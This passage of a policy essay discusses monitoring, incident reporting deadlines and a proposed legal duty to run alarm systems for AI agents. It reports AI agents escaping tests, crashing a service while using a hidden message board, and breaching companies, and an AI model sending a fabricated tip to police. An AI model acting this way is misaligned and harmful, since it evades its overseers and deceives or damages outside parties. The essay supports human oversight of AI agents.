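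Operators should test their monitors by attacking them, using both people and AI systems. The agencies limit AI-run attacks to tests where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems, which is sensible given that several models escaped from tests over the summer. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, as OpenAI did in October for the July attack.

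The practices would have given OpenAI good reasons to keep its hacking test closed in July, after agents crashed the Artifactory service. Staff would first have looked for hidden communication channels and similar behaviour in other agents. Senior leaders would also have had to find the risk acceptable, but that safeguard depends on what they know, and the people handling the outage did not know about the message board.

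Companies aren't obliged to follow the published practices, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could matter in lawsuits, contracts and insurance. It also advises companies to consider having their lawyers direct investigations so that the findings stay protected from disclosure. That is ordinary legal advice, but it is in tension with the last practice, which encourages companies to share details with the public as early as feasible.

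A co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the practices from the victims' perspective in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts roughly 30 disclosures by four AI companies between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He objects that the four monitoring layers leave out the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other companies' systems. Those systems keep their own logs of the agent's actions, which the agent cannot reach. His company sells security services, so he stands to gain from the argument, but his point about independent records is sound.

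NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and may update its guide to managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in a NIST workshop in May wanted telemetry that captures an agent's reasoning, because ordinary security tools may miss unauthorised actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they also had difficulty with AI systems that may behave differently each time, because investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. Investigators therefore can't rely on running the agent again to fill gaps in the original log.

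CISA has since given similar advice about human attackers who use AI tools. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* describes an alert of 30 November that recommends keeping logs on a separate, tamper-protected platform, watching for disabled security tools, and deciding in advance who has the authority to contain an attack. In OpenAI's September incident, it was unclear who had that authority even though the warning arrived on time.

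### A deadline that starts too late

On 18 July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia. TechRadar reports that the tip went undetected for 72 days, which puts the discovery at 28 September. The tip probably doesn't meet the legal definitions of an incident, but its dates illustrate how the deadlines would work for one that did.

| Deadline after discovery | Where it appears | Report due | Days after the event |
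|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | SB 53, imminent danger | 29 September | 73 |
| 72 hours | RAISE Act | 1 October | 75 |
| 5 days | Code of Practice, cybersecurity breaches | 3 October | 77 |
| 15 days | AI Act and SB 53, most incidents | 13 October | 87 |

Replacing the longest deadline with the shortest would bring the report forward by two weeks. If an alert had exposed the tip on the day it was sent, even a 15-day deadline would have ended on 2 August, 58 days before the earliest date in the table. If nobody had discovered the tip, no report would have been due.

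Evidence can also be lost when an incident is discovered late. Many organisations keep security logs for 90 days. At those organisations, logs from 18 July would expire on 16 October, three days after the 15-day deadline. In the Medicare case, the developer told Australia after 84 days, less than a week before 90-day logs would have expired. TechRadar reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, which would have been too late for 90-day logs.

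Deadlines of this kind also give companies a reason to monitor their agents less. A company that hardly monitors its agents can still comply fully, whereas one that monitors them closely discovers more incidents, so it has more deadlines to meet and may face more penalties for missing them.

### Whether the alarm should be compulsory

That incentive is the best argument for legally requiring the alarm itself. Much of the harm also falls on outsiders, who can't pay for better monitoring of another company's agents or even find out how good the current monitoring is. Regulators have imposed similar requirements on railways and the grid. The grid standard requires the alarm monitor but doesn't prescribe how to build it, so companies can adopt better methods as they appear.

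Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, say that best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI are still at an early stage. A detailed law written now might commit companies to monitors that read an agent's chain of thought, just as that reasoning becomes less reliable.

Cost is a fair objection to a broad duty. If monitoring added 20% to computing costs, as OpenAI estimated for its own, a small developer that spends $10 million a year on computing would need another $2 million, though cheap initial checks could reduce this. A fixed requirement would be hardest on companies whose agents can do the least damage, so a legislator would want to set a threshold.

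Privacy is harder to deal with because a monitor that judges conduct has to read what the agent reads, which may include medical records or private letters. It is also difficult to delete a person's data from a log that nobody can alter. National Law Review advises companies to work out before an incident how to reconcile their evidence practices with their duties to limit the data they keep. Network counters and canaries expose less personal information, but they also detect fewer problems.

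False reports would be a problem only if the law required companies to send their alerts to the government. If 20 developers each forwarded seven alerts a day, OpenAI's early rate, a government office would receive about 51,000 a year. At an hour per alert, it would need about 28 full-time staff to read them, and those staff might soon become desensitized, as nurses do to bedside alarms. Requiring that alerts go to the company's own overseer, and that only confirmed incidents be reported to the government, would avoid this.

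A narrow legal duty already seems justified. A law could require developers of the most capable models to have a monitor whose failure alerts a person or stops the AI's work. Developers would have to prove that this works by switching the monitor off at unannounced times and recording how long the response takes. The test needs no customer data and very little computing power. It would expose an alarm system that had failed silently, as FirstEnergy's did, but not a responder who reads a true alert and lets the run continue. To test for that, the company would also have to stage misconduct and have an outside auditor watch what its staff do with the alert.
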